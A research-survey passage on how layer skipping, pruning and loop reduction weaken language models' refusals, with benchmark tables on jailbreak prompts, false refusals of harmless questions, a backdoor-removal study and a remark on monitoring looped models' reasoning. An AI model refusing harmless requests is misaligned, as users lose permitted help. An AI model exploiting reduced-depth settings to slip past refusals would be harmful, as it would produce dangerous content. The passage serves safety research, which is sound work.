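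Wynn and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring the final answer, but their loss measures correctness, not harm, so accurate instructions for making a weapon would count as a success. The fallback wouldn't help either if the request itself is harmful, because it removes the context but keeps the request.

An operator could replace the loss with a judge's score for harmful answers and calibrate the threshold in the same way. The limit would apply only to requests like those in the calibration set, and only as far as the judge is reliable. The operator would also need to compare the early-exit model with the full model on harmful requests without added context, since skipping layers can itself weaken refusals.

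## Safety tests of models that skip layers to save computation

Some models decide token by token which layers to skip. Until October 2026, engineers judged these models by tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. That month, Li and Harris published safety tests of two of them, FlexiDepth and DiffSkip. Both gave harmful answers far more often than the model they were built from.

### A router and an adapter at each layer

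FlexiDepth comes from Luo, Wang and Yan (2025), in *Adaptive Layer-skipping in Pre-trained LLMs*. They added two small trained networks, a router and an adapter, to each of the last 16 layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. The original weights stay as they were. For each token, the router computes a score g between 0 and 1. If g is above a threshold, the token goes through the layer. Otherwise the adapter, a feed-forward network one-sixteenth as wide as the layer's own, stands in for it:

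run: new vector = x + attention + g · feed-forward

skip: new vector = x + (1 − g) · adapter

Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and one number in the token's vector is 10. With a score of 0.8, the token goes through the layer. If the attention part adds 1 and the feed-forward part outputs 5, the result is 10 + 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 15. With a score of 0.3, the token skips the layer. If the adapter outputs 4, the result is 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 12.8.

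The router and adapters learn to predict the next token under a penalty that grows with the square of the number of layers each token uses. Cutting a token from 16 layers to 15 therefore reduces the penalty about twice as much as cutting it from 8 to 7.

With eight layers skipped, FlexiDepth kept 100.7% of the original model's average score on six benchmarks, whereas deleting eight layers with ShortGPT kept 32.0%. That comparison used a different version of FlexiDepth for each task, chosen to skip eight layers. A single version kept 102.1% and skipped between 2 and 10.4 layers, depending on the task. A version trained without the adapters kept only 28.1%. FlexiDepth ran no faster than the original model, because the tokens in a batch take different paths and managing those paths used up the time saved.

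The number of layers FlexiDepth used depended on the task, averaging 22 per token to copy a paragraph and 30 to continue one. The same three researchers, Luo, Wang and Yan (2025), also built DiffSkip, which skips only feed-forward parts. They explain that the router bases its decisions on how the attention part has just changed the token's vector, because in most layers the feed-forward part changes the vector in a similar direction. With eight feed-forward parts skipped, DiffSkip kept 91.3% of the original performance.

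### Keys and values for tokens that skip a layer

A token that skips a layer may leave no keys and values there for later tokens to use. Attention takes a weighted sum of the available tokens' values. The weights sum to one, so a missing token's weight goes to the others.

Suppose the current word at layer 20 gives a weight of 0.6 to the earlier word "not", 0.3 to another word and 0.1 to itself. If one coordinate of the three words' values is 10, 2 and 0 respectively, the attention output for that coordinate is 6.6. If "not" skips layer 20 and stores nothing there, the other two weights become 0.75 and 0.25, and the output falls to 1.5. The model may still pick up "not" at other layers, but layer 20 can no longer use it.

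FlexiDepth therefore computes keys and values even for tokens that skip the layer, and DiffSkip avoids the problem by always running attention. When Luo and colleagues trained a version of FlexiDepth that stored no keys and values for skipped tokens, it kept 84.3% of the original performance. Its GSM8K accuracy was 36.6%, compared with 65.7% for the standard version.

The same omission did far more damage to SafeDepth, which Li and Harris built to skip layers more safely. Without the stored keys and values, its GSM8K accuracy fell from 66.64% to 0.83%. It also gave harmful answers to 68.80% of harmful requests and refused 66.00% of harmless ones. A model this badly damaged often writes nonsense, so these two rates may be poor measures of how readily it helps or refuses. The damage may have been greater because SafeDepth can skip any of its 32 layers, while FlexiDepth can skip only the last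 16.

*AVERT* (Zheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that stores no keys or values for a token at the layers it skips. The model runs every layer for the prompt and the first two steps of the answer, then aims for an average depth that the operator sets for each request. With a target of 60%, Llama-3.1-8B used between 2 and 31 of its 32 layers per token in one answer. Storing keys and values for skipped tokens could improve quality, but omitting them lowered peak memory use and generally made the model faster at low targets.

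The model's GSM8K accuracy was 2.0% at a target of 40%, compared with 42.5% at a target of 100%. Zheng and colleagues measured how well the model followed instructions and solved problems, but not whether it refused harmful requests. They ran every layer for the prompt, which still matters for safety because skipping layers at that stage caused most of the damage in FlexiDepth.

### More harmful answers with similar exam scores

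Li and Harris scored every answer with a classifier called WildGuard. The table gives results in per cent for the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the two skipping models, two models shortened to 24 layers, and SafeDepth. WildJailbreak contains harmful requests worded to get past a model's refusals. HarmBench contains harmful requests, and HarmBench-HJ combines such requests with deceptive wording written by people. XSTest contains harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process.

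| Model | WildJailbreak, harmful | HarmBench, harmful | HarmBench-HJ, harmful | XSTest, false refusals | Looping answers on WildJailbreak | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.33 | 3.77 | 9.00 | 4.40 | 0.00 | 66.95 | 70.36 |
| FlexiDepth | 41.67 | 11.95 | 55.44 | 12.00 | 4.17 | 65.52 | 65.66 |
| DiffSkip | 31.25 | 11.95 | 45.56 | 12.00 | 91.67 | 63.43 | 63.28 |
| ShortGPT | 60.42 | 70.44 | 87.00 | 76.80 | 97.92 | 30.34 | 2.05 |
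| LaCo | 41.67 | 20.75 | 62.94 | 46.40 | 88.54 | 33.86 | 2.58 |
| SafeDepth | 30.21 | 5.72 | 25.25 | 4.00 | 5.21 | 58.79 | 66.64 |

FlexiDepth's MMLU score is within 1.5 points of the original model's, but its harmful-response rate on WildJailbreak is five times as high. It still refused most direct requests but became much more vulnerable to jailbreaks. Its harmful-response rate rose by about 8 points on HarmBench and from 0.32% to 1.60% on StrongREJECT, which both use direct requests. On HarmBench-HJ, which uses jailbreak prompts, the rate rose by 46 points. Testing only direct requests would have missed most of the increase.

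Skipping layers made the model worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and whether it erred toward refusing or answering depended on the wording of the request. FlexiDepth's false refusals rose from 4.40% to 12.00% on XSTest but fell from 21.88% to 5.47% on harmless WildJailbreak requests.

The scores for ShortGPT and LaCo are harder to interpret because about 90% or more of their answers fell into repetition. ShortGPT appears to help with most harmful requests and refuse most harmless ones, but it solves only 2% of school mathematics problems. The judge may be labeling broken text, some of which would be useless to anyone. Filtering out broken text, as researchers have done with models that run the same layers repeatedly, would make these scores more informative.

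An answer that ends in a loop can still be useful. DiffSkip looped on 95% of GSM8K problems, almost always running to the 512-token limit, but still got 63% of them right. It probably gave the answer and then failed to stop. Its harmful answers could also contain real help before the repetition begins.

Another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, showed the clearest loss of safety without looping. With Router-Tuning, a method that trains small routers to skip whole layers, its harmful-response rate on HarmBench rose from 4.40% to 81.13%. Only 2.08% of its answers on WildJailbreak looped, and its accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, rose slightly to 72%. Its MMLU score fell from 73.57 to 55.54, but a model that can still solve that many mathematics problems can probably also give harmful answers that are useful.

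### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A language model first processes the whole prompt, then writes the answer one token at a time. To find out which stage matters more for safety, Li and Harris made FlexiDepth run all its layers during one stage while still skipping layers during the other. They kept the trained weights and the prompts the same.

| Layers restored | WildJailbreak, harmful (%) | HarmBench, harmful (%) | StrongREJECT, harmful (%) | XSTest, false refusals (%) |
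|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.67 | 11.9 | 1.6 | 12.0 |
| While reading the prompt | 9.6 | 5.0 | 0.3 | 27.6 |
| While writing the answer | 36.4 | 13.2 | 2.2 | 4.8 |
| Both | 7.6 | 5.0 | 0.6 | 7.2 |

On WildJailbreak, running every layer for the prompt removed most of the increase in harmful answers, while running every layer for the answer removed little of it. Running every layer for the answer also slightly increased harmful answers on the other two tests. The restored rates fit counts of 24, 91 and 19 out of 250 requests, but the starting rate fits 40 out of 96, so the rates may come from samples of different sizes. Even so, the difference between 24 and 91 harmful answers is too large to be due to chance.

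When FlexiDepth ran all its layers for the prompt but not for the answer, it refused more than a quarter of the harmless XSTest questions, so part of its apparent gain in safety came from refusing more requests of every kind. It gave few harmful answers and few false refusals only when all its layers ran in both stages.

With every layer running, FlexiDepth's harmful-response rate was close to the original model's 8.33%. This suggests that the frozen layers could still produce refusals and that the additional harmful responses came from the paths that skip layers. The result doesn't show whether the cause was the missing layers or the adapters that replaced them. The adapters were trained on general instruction data without a separate safety objective, so they might have made the model more likely to answer harmful requests.

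### Which layer matters

Restoring every skipped layer adds a lot of computation, so a second experiment restored one layer at a time. These runs started from a harmful-response rate of 50.0% on WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 41.67% in the first experiment, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. Restoring layer 18 or layer 20 while the model read the prompt lowered the rate to 21.9%. Restoring layer 23 lowered it only to 46.9%, and restoring layer 32 left it at 50.0%. Restoring layer 18 only while the model generated its answer had no effect.

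All these rates are multiples of 1/32, so the sample may have been as small as 32 prompts. With 32 prompts, the difference between 46.9% and 50.0% would be a single answer. The fall to 21.9% would be nine answers, which is stronger evidence but still imprecise.

Each run restored one layer, so this experiment controls for the number of layers restored, much as a size-matched random control does, and shows that the choice of layer mattered. Li and Harris also report that restoring some layers increased harmful answers, so running more of the model does not always make it safer. Tests of early exit gave similarly mixed results. In *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026) found that exiting Llama-3-8B about halfway through the network made it far more resistant to adversarial prompts than the full model,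 but it also lost much of its capability. In Llama-2-7B, exiting about halfway barely improved resistance.

Li and Harris tested whether layers 18 and 20 matter because the model needs them to recognise a harmful request. They trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on the vector of the prompt's last token at each layer. The probe at layer 16 had an AUROC of 0.946, meaning that it would score a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one 94.6% of the time. FlexiDepth never skips the first 16 layers, so the information that a request is harmful is usually present before any skipping starts.

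That information did not ensure a refusal. For 62 of 200 harmful prompts, the probe at layer 20 classified the prompt as harmful, but the model still gave a harmful answer. In one case, the model refused to write a fake news report about a government disaster when it ran layer 21 for the prompt, but wrote the report when it skipped that layer. In another, running layer 20 instead of skipping it changed a harmful answer to a refusal.

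Such reversals were rare. When two judges had to agree on each answer, skipping a single later layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer in six combinations of prompt and layer and left 170 other refusals unchanged. Running a missing layer produced a refusal in one combination.

Another test separated the model's tendency to refuse from its understanding of the task. The researchers replaced the layer 16 vector for the last token of a request for a tutorial on repairing security flaws with the vector from a request to exploit them. The model began with "I am not capable of providing tutorials", then explained how to repair the flaws. A random vector of the same length did not produce this opening. This is a single example, but it fits the other evidence that the signal to refuse and the content of the request are partly separate.

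### Training a router to avoid harmful answers

A router might learn to avoid any skipping decisions that lead to harmful answers. SafeDepth adds a router and adapters to all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The router's inputs are the token's vector, the layer number and whether the model is reading the prompt or writing the answer.

Li and Harris first trained each adapter to imitate the output of the layer it replaces. They then trained the router and adapters together to predict the right tokens, stay close to the full model's probabilities and run fewer layers. Without any safety training, the resulting model gave harmful answers to 46.80% of WildJailbreak requests.

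For the safety training, the researchers had to find which of the router's decisions to run or skip a layer led to a harmful answer, which may be hundreds of tokens long. They reversed the decisions at one layer for every token in the prompt and had the model write a new answer. If the new answer was safe, they returned to the original route and reversed the decision for one token at a time. They tried both running skipped layers and skipping layers that had run. When no single change was enough, they tested combinations. They also included harmless requests so that the router wouldn't learn to make the model refuse everything.

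The router then learned to favour the changes that had produced safe and complete answers. The main part of its training loss for each request is

loss = −log [ Σ exp(scores of successful changes) / Σ exp(scores of all tested changes) ]

Suppose the researchers tested three changes and one succeeded. If the router gives all three a score of 0, the loss is log 3, or 1.10. Raising the successful change's score to 2 lowers the loss to 0.24. Once the router is trained, SafeDepth runs without a judge or a search.

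This training made layer skipping safer. Compared with FlexiDepth, SafeDepth lowered the harmful-response rate from 55.44% to 25.25% on HarmBench-HJ and from 41.00% to 21.00% on a set of attacks from JailbreakBench. Its false refusals on XSTest fell to 4.00%, slightly below the original model's 4.40%. The safety training used requests from WildJailbreak, so the improvement on other test sets is good evidence that what the router learned generalizes beyond its training examples.

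On WildJailbreak, SafeDepth gave harmful answers to 30.21% of requests, more than three times the original model's rate. It removed only about a third of the increase that FlexiDepth had caused. The rates are consistent with 29 harmful answers out of 96 requests for SafeDepth, 30 for DiffSkip and 40 for FlexiDepth. The 11-answer difference from FlexiDepth is weak evidence on its own that SafeDepth is safer, and the difference from DiffSkip is only one answer.

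SafeDepth also lost more general knowledge than FlexiDepth. Its MMLU score was 58.79, compared with 65.52 for FlexiDepth and 66.95 for the original model. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from the original model's 53.40 to 47.13. SafeDepth retained other abilities better. GSM8K accuracy was 66.64%, and the score on one programming test rose from 31.10% to 33.41%. Safety training lowered GSM8K accuracy by about one point, so most of the loss on that test came from skipping layers.

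SafeDepth used 29.7% fewer operations than the original model on GSM8K but about 35% more on WildJailbreak, because its answers there averaged 252 tokens compared with the original model's 123. Refusals are short, so a model that answers harmful requests can use more computation in total even if it runs fewer layers per token.

The original model gave fewer harmful answers than any of these skipping models on all five test sets, so an operator has little reason to choose one of them for safety. SafeDepth's results are more useful as evidence that the choice of layers affects refusals and that training can improve that choice.

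### Leaving the image encoder early

Removing layers from a vision-language model's image encoder can weaken refusals even when the language model stays complete. The encoder turns a picture into vectors that the language model can use. In LLaVA-1.5, the encoder has 24 layers, and the language model normally receives the output of the second-to-last one. In *Layer-wise Alignment*, Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) gave it the output of earlier layers instead. They paired harmful written requests with harmless pictures.

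They also tried to repair the damage with reinforcement learning. The language model wrote answers while receiving the output of a chosen encoder layer, and a separate reward model scored them. Training then changed the language model, but not the encoder, in small steps to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The table gives the average percentage of answers judged harmful before and after this retraining. The last column gives accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures before retraining.

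| Encoder layer used | Custom prompts | Red-team prompts | AdvBench prompts | Picture questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 75.38 → 45.15 | 53.79 → 18.40 | 83.33 → 67.89 | 24.80 |
| 9–16 | 70.00 → 47.50 | 49.33 → 9.57 | 53.53 → 37.78 | 47.25 |
| 17–24 | 48.50 → 21.25 | 48.62 → 3.53 | 51.20 → 21.60 | 74.14 |

Before retraining, exits from the first eight layers produced the most harmful answers on all three test sets, though the difference was small on the red-team prompts. Bachu and colleagues think the language model had learned to refuse only with vectors from the usual layer, so refusals became less reliable when the vectors differed from those. Their explanation also fits FlexiDepth, where an adapter's output replaces the output the model had during safety training.

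The figures for the earliest layers probably overstate the danger. The judge, Llama Guard, counted a reply as harmful even if it agreed to a dangerous request without giving instructions. The reward model distinguished such replies from detailed ones, and it gave the earliest layers better scores than the late ones. Early exit also made the model far worse at its ordinary task, and it answered only 24.80% of picture questions correctly.

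Retraining helped most on the red-team prompts, which came from the same collection as the training prompts. On AdvBench prompts, the retrained model still gave harmful answers 67.89% of the time with exits from the first eight layers. Average accuracy on picture questions barely changed, from 48.73% before retraining to 48.23% after. The supporting theory accounts for improvement only at the encoder layer used in training, so an operator who allows several exits would have to train and test the model with each one.

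### Keeping the parts that are active on harmful prompts

Another approach removes smaller parts for each input but protects those that refusals may need. *Probe Pruning* (2025) first runs a small part of the input through the model to estimate which input channels matter, then removes the others for the full run. Input channels are individual columns of the weight matrices in the attention and feed-forward parts. Removing one in a feed-forward part has the same effect as switching off one neuron.

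Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, added a safety check to this method. They first recorded how active each channel was on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. At run time, their method compares the current input with both records using KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. If the input looks more like the harmful prompts, the method keeps the channels most active on such prompts and chooses the others to keep by the usual scores.

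Suppose three channels account for 50%, 30% and 20% of the activity on a new prompt. The record for harmful prompts is 60%, 30% and 10%, and the record for harmless ones is 20%, 30% and 50%. The divergence is about 0.05 from the harmful record and 0.27 from the harmless one, so the method should protect the reserved channels. The inequality printed in the paper is reversed and would protect them when a prompt looked harmless, but the description and diagram make clear that the method is meant to protect them when a prompt looks harmful.

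Llama-2-7B refused 57% of WildJailbreak prompts when the new method removed 30% of the channels in the layers open to pruning. It refused 38% when ordinary *Probe Pruning* removed the same share and 32% when the researchers removed that share at random, which shows that the choice of channels mattered. The new method also did better than both alternatives on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model.

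Even with protection, the pruned model was less safe than the unpruned one. Patel and colleagues measured how often a pruned model accepted prompts that the unpruned model refused. In their results table, this false acceptance rate for Llama-2-7B was 25.4% with protection and 31.3% without it. The text gives 21.6% and 35.3% for what appears to be the same comparison, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

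Toxicity scores also favoured the new method, but they are weak evidence of safety. Harmful instructions can be polite, and the researchers warn that heavily pruned models may score well because their text is flat and incoherent. The method also depends on recognising a harmful prompt before it removes anything. If a harmful request activated the model in the same way as a harmless one, it would not trigger the protection, and the model would lose the channels reserved for harmful prompts.

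## Safety measured loop by loop in recurrent-depth models

Skipping a layer reduces computation and also removes whatever that layer's weights contribute. Recurrent-depth models allow a cleaner experiment because they can do less computation while still using every weight. They apply the same block of layers several times, and the operator can choose the number of repetitions, or loops, for each run. Unlike FlexiDepth, they need no adapter to stand in for a skipped layer.

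### One block of layers, used repeatedly

A recurrent-depth model feeds the block's output back into the block:

h(k+1) = f(h(k), x)

Here h(k) is the model's internal state after k loops, x is the input text and f is the shared block.

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Ouro models, which repeat their whole stack of layers. Ouro-1.4B has 24 layers and normally runs four loops, so a token goes through 96 layer computations. Huginn-0125, introduced in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025), repeats only its four middle layers. The two layers before them process the input, and the two after them produce the output. With 32 loops, the model's eight layers give a depth of 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132.

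Each loop takes time, so operators have a reason to run fewer. In *Towards One-Loop Inference for Looped Language Models*, Zhao and Tang (2026) replaced later loops with a small predictor. With at most two real loops, accuracy stayed within three points of a three-loop baseline in all 12 settings. They judged the method on accuracy and speed. Looping has also reached large models. According to Maier (2026), in *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice*, the Chinese lab Z.ai announced a looped model with 750 billion parameters in November 2026.

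Zhu and colleagues had already found that Ouro's answers to 330 harmful requests became less harmful as the number of loops rose from one to eight, although its exam scores peaked at about four. But harmfulness scores could fall either because the model recognises harmful requests better or because it refuses more requests of every kind.

### The refusal gap and the filter for broken text

Azizi, Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, measured both kinds of refusal. They tested Huginn and four Ouro models: two sizes, each in a base version and a "Thinking" version with extra reasoning training. They used 260 harmful and 200 harmless requests, half of the harmless ones matched by topic to harmful ones. Their main measure is

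refusal gap = refusal rate on harmful requests − refusal rate on harmless requests

With four loops, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking refused 87.3% of harmful requests and 4.6% of harmless ones, a gap of 82.7 points. The gap would be zero for a model that refused every request or none.

Running fewer loops can also produce broken text, which can mislead the judge that scores the answers. Azizi and colleagues therefore dropped an answer if more than 25% of its three-word sequences had already appeared in it, or if more than 2% of its neighbouring word pairs were the same word twice. For example, the filter would drop "stir the soup then stir the soup then serve" because two of its seven three-word sequences (29%) are repeats.

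They also measured refusals in four ways, each with a different weakness. With ordinary generation, a Thinking model may reach the token limit before it answers. Forcing the model to stop thinking and answer avoids this, but the answers may still differ in length between loop counts. Cutting all of a prompt's answers to the length of the shortest removes that difference but may discard help that comes late. The fourth method compares the probability of a fixed refusal with that of a sentence that begins to comply, without generating any text, although the model might never write either one.

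The three methods that generate text agreed to within 3.5 points whenever the model ran at least two loops. The fourth method also showed a loss of safety for Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, which preferred the complying sentence on 40.5% of harmful prompts with four loops and 77.0% with one. On harmless prompts, the share rose only from 76% to 78%. For Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, the fourth method showed no loss of safety, even at one loop, where the model's written answers were far more harmful.

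### What happens at half the depth

The table shows the results for ordinary generation as percentages, with the refusal gap in percentage points. The safety figures include only answers that passed the filter.

| Model | Loops | Harmful requests: answers kept by the filter | Harmful-response rate | False refusals | Refusal gap | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 4 | 92.3 | 7.9 | 15.0 | 73.7 | 78.3 |
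| | 3 | 92.3 | 11.7 | 12.0 | 72.6 | 71.7 |
| | 2 | 88.1 | 23.6 | 15.1 | 56.5 | 70.0 |
| | 1 | 58.5 | 27.0 | 40.0 | 26.4 | 43.3 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 4 | 100.0 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 82.7 | 77.5 |
| | 3 | 99.6 | 5.4 | 7.2 | 78.5 | 79.2 |
| | 2 | 99.2 | 20.5 | 6.2 | 64.4 | 69.2 |
| | 1 | 37.7 | 62.2 | 17.3 | 13.3 | 30.8 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 4 | 100.0 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 83.4 | 80.0 |
| | 3 | 100.0 | 3.8 | 6.5 | 81.5 | 78.3 |
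| | 2 | 100.0 | 5.4 | 6.1 | 80.1 | 78.3 |
| | 1 | 96.2 | 34.4 | 13.3 | 46.3 | 51.7 |

When run for only two of its four loops, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking kept 89% of its accuracy on school mathematics, but its harmful-response rate rose from 3.8% to 20.5%. This increase, from about 10 harmful answers to 53, is too large to be due to chance, but the exact ratio is less certain because the starting rate is so low. When Azizi and colleagues used sampling instead of greedy decoding, the rate rose from 6.8% to 21.0%, about threefold rather than fivefold.

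The model could still detect harmful requests. A probe on its internal state separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.967 after one loop and 0.986 after four. Li and Harris found a similar split between detecting harmful requests and refusing them in FlexiDepth.

Reducing the larger model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, from four loops to two had little effect. It gave about five more harmful answers and solved two fewer mathematics problems. Its refusals weakened substantially only at one loop, where its mathematics score also fell by a third.

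Azizi and colleagues offer limited evidence for their claim that refusal disappears faster than task ability. At one loop, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking kept 39.8% of its mathematics accuracy and 16.1% of its refusal gap. The difference of 23.7 points has a 95% interval of 4.6 to 43.0 and is based on the 98 harmful and 75 harmless requests whose answers passed the filter. For the other two models in the table, the interval includes zero.

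The order also depends on the task. On AIME 2025, a much harder mathematics test, Zhu and colleagues found that Ouro-1.4B-Thinking's score fell from 46.3% with four loops to 25.0% with two. The model therefore kept 54% of its AIME score, compared with 78% of its refusal gap.

### Ordinary models and conflicting results

Azizi and colleagues removed layers from two ordinary models to test whether any loss of computation has this effect. Without two of its 28 layers, Qwen3-1.7B kept 62.5% of its GSM8K accuracy and 89.4% of its refusal gap, so accuracy fell more than the refusal gap, the reverse of Ouro. Qwen2.5-1.5B showed the same pattern after losing one layer. But this doesn't hold for all ordinary transformers, since FlexiDepth kept 93% of its GSM8K accuracy while its harmful-response rate rose fivefold. The difference may depend on which layers are missing and what replaces them.

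More loops did not always make Ouro safer either. In *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) measured how often the base models answered plainly worded harmful requests from four test sets. With one, two, three and four loops, Ouro-1.4B answered 25.9%, 39.3%, 26.9% and 24.4% of the requests, and Ouro-2.6B answered 41.1%, 21.7%, 29.6% and 28.3%. These results partly agree with those of Azizi and colleagues, who also found that halving the full depth made the smaller model less safe but not the larger one.

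The two studies disagree about whether prompts designed to get past refusals work better with more loops or with fewer. They used different prompts and judges, and only Azizi and colleagues filtered out broken text. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, found that more loops can also make a model's written reasoning harder to monitor on some tasks.

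### Two repairs at run time

Ouro has a built-in exit gate that sets how many loops the model runs. After each loop, the gate outputs a probability of stopping there, and the model stops once the cumulative probability reaches a threshold. If the gate outputs 0.2 after the first loop and 0.5 after the second, the cumulative probability is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, so a threshold of 0.5 stops the model after two loops.

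Zhu and colleagues trained the gate only to continue when another loop would improve next-token prediction. It could still protect refusals if it ran more loops on harmful requests, but the average difference between harmful and harmless requests was at most 0.06 of a loop in every model and setting. With the gate set to stop earliest, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking averaged 2.44 loops on harmful requests and 2.40 on harmless ones.

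Even so, the gate worked well in Ouro-1.4B, which kept a refusal gap of 70.3 points with 46% of the usual computation. The gap was 71.2 points at full depth and 46.6 at a fixed depth that used the same computation as the gate (all figures are before filtering). In the two Thinking models, the refusal gap with the gate was within about four points of the gap at a fixed depth. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) reports that simple confidence rules, like those used for early exit, can match or beat learned gates, but it compares them on accuracy and computation, not on refusals.

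The other fix is to choose a depth for each request. Azizi and colleagues simulated an ideal rule that knew how the model would respond at every depth. On Ouro-1.4B, it reached a refusal gap of 89.6 points with an average of 1.5 loops, better than running all four loops every time. This probably overstates what a real rule could achieve, because the ideal rule could select a depth where the model gave the right response by chance. If each of four depths independently had a 70% chance of refusing a request, at least one would refuse it about 99% of the time.

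They then simulated a rule that used one depth for all harmful requests and another for all harmless ones. It did little better than using a single depth for every request. They concluded that the right depth depends on the individual prompt, so predicting harmfulness isn't enough to choose it.

That conclusion depends on the mix of requests. In the test set, 57% of requests were harmful, so giving them more loops used much of the compute budget. If only 1% were harmful, and Ouro-1.4B-Thinking ran four loops for those and two for the rest, it would average 2.02 loops. By the figures in the table, it would refuse 87.3% of harmful requests and 6.2% of harmless ones, a gap of 81.1 points, which is almost the full-depth value. Nobody has tested such a rule, and it would need a detector that also recognised disguised requests. Users with harmless requests would also get the two-loop model's weaker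 mathematics.

### Safety training at randomly chosen depths

Standard safety training scores only the answer after the last loop, so nothing requires the model to refuse after earlier loops. Azizi and colleagues' measurements inside the models fit this explanation. The signal associated with refusing was still changing after the first loop, and it had settled most in Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, which kept the most refusal behaviour.

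Small adapters for Ouro-1.4B were trained on 1,200 harmful requests paired with refusals, 600 ordinary instructions and 600 solved mathematics problems. One version was trained only on the loss after the last loop, and the other on the loss after one randomly chosen loop for each example. If the loss on a refusal is 2.4, 1.2, 0.4 and 0.2 after loops one to four, the first version trains on a loss of 0.2 and the second on an average loss of 1.05, mostly from the first two loops.

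The next table compares the two versions, averaged over three training runs, with the untrained model.

| Training | Loops | Harmful-response rate (%) | False refusals (%) | Refusal gap (points) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 27.0 | 40.0 | 26.4 | 43.3 |
| | 2 | 23.6 | 15.1 | 56.5 | 70.0 |
| | 4 | 7.9 | 15.0 | 73.7 | 78.3 |
| Last loop | 1 | 2.9 | 89.9 | 6.6 | 33.1 |
| | 2 | 1.5 | 36.2 | 61.4 | 63.9 |
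| | 4 | 0.9 | 20.3 | 76.5 | 78.9 |
| Random loop | 1 | 1.3 | 54.9 | 43.0 | 29.4 |
| | 2 | 1.2 | 28.3 | 69.3 | 61.9 |
| | 4 | 1.4 | 17.4 | 79.6 | 75.0 |

Random-depth and last-loop training both nearly eliminated harmful answers at every depth shown, but the model distinguished harmful from harmless requests better with random depths. At one loop, the refusal gap was 37.1 to 52.0 points across the three runs with random-depth training, compared with 2.4 to 11.8 with last-loop training. Even with random depths, the model still refused more than half of harmless requests at one loop and more than a quarter at two.

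Azizi and colleagues say that random-depth training did not reduce accuracy at full depth. In their main run, GSM8K accuracy was the same as without this training, but the average over three runs was about three points lower. With 120 problems, that difference could be due to chance. A small loss is still plausible, because Ma (2026) reports in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* that pretraining over a broad range of depths, as Huginn's developers did, weakens the training signal at the depth the model will use.

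Huginn was pretrained at random depths, but that wasn't enough to make its refusals work at every depth. The released model distinguished only weakly between harmful and harmless requests, with a refusal gap of 33.3 points at 32 loops, so Azizi and colleagues gave it safety training.

| Loops | Last-loop training: harmful-response rate (%) | Refusal gap (points) | Random-loop training: harmful-response rate (%) | Refusal gap (points) |
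|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.4 | −19.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 19.4 | 45.3 | 4.0 | 37.9 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 52.3 | 2.7 | 45.8 |
| 32 | 3.1 | 57.0 | 1.9 | 53.2 |

Random-depth training kept Huginn's harmful-response rate at or below 4.0% at every depth tested. From four loops upward, however, its refusal gap was smaller than with last-loop training, so part of the added safety came from refusing more harmless requests. At one loop, it hardly distinguished the two kinds of request at all. (The one-loop figures for last-loop training are unreliable because only 11.9% of answers to harmful requests passed the filter.)

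Training a model at every loop doesn't always make it safer. Wang, Qi and colleagues trained Ouro with a preference loss, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, averaged over all four loops. Averaging gives each loop the same weight as choosing one at random does on average, but the model was no safer than one trained only at the last loop. This may be because both answers were unsafe in 44% of the training pairs.

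SafeBridge adds safety labels for each answer and a few trainable settings for each loop after the first. On plainly worded harmful requests, it lowered Ouro-1.4B's harmful-response rate to 0.3% or less at two, three and four loops. At one loop, which SafeBridge does not train directly, the rate was still 15.0%. The model also refused 51.6% of harmless XSTest questions at two loops, compared with 6.0% at four.

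## Trials of deleting parts located after training

Li and Harris found that skipping a single layer can occasionally turn a refusal into a harmful answer. Other researchers have tried to make trained models safer by finding and deleting only the parts that produce harmful answers or carry a dangerous ability. Some of these deletions sharply reduced harmful answers. But most of the methods choose parts by how active they are, and a model can often work without its most active parts.

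### Backdoors and toxic text

Deletion as a safety measure began with small classifiers. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) wanted to remove backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a network and activates with a trigger, such as a sticker on a traffic sign. They expected some neurons to respond to the trigger and stay almost inactive otherwise, so they deleted the neurons least active on clean data. An attacker who anticipated this could hide the backdoor in neurons that ordinary inputs also use, so the researchers also fine-tuned the network on clean data. In some cases, the combination cut the attack's success rate to zero and lowered accuracy on clean inputs by only 0.4%.

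Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023) applied a similar idea to the language model GPT-2 in *Circuit Breaking*. They treated the model as a graph with about 11,600 connections between its components and used a small set of toxic examples to learn which to cut. Cutting 12 of them reduced toxic text and did little damage to the model's predictions on other text. Toxic language is easier to remove than dangerous knowledge, though, because a model can avoid it by choosing different words.

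### Fewer harmful answers after a targeted deletion

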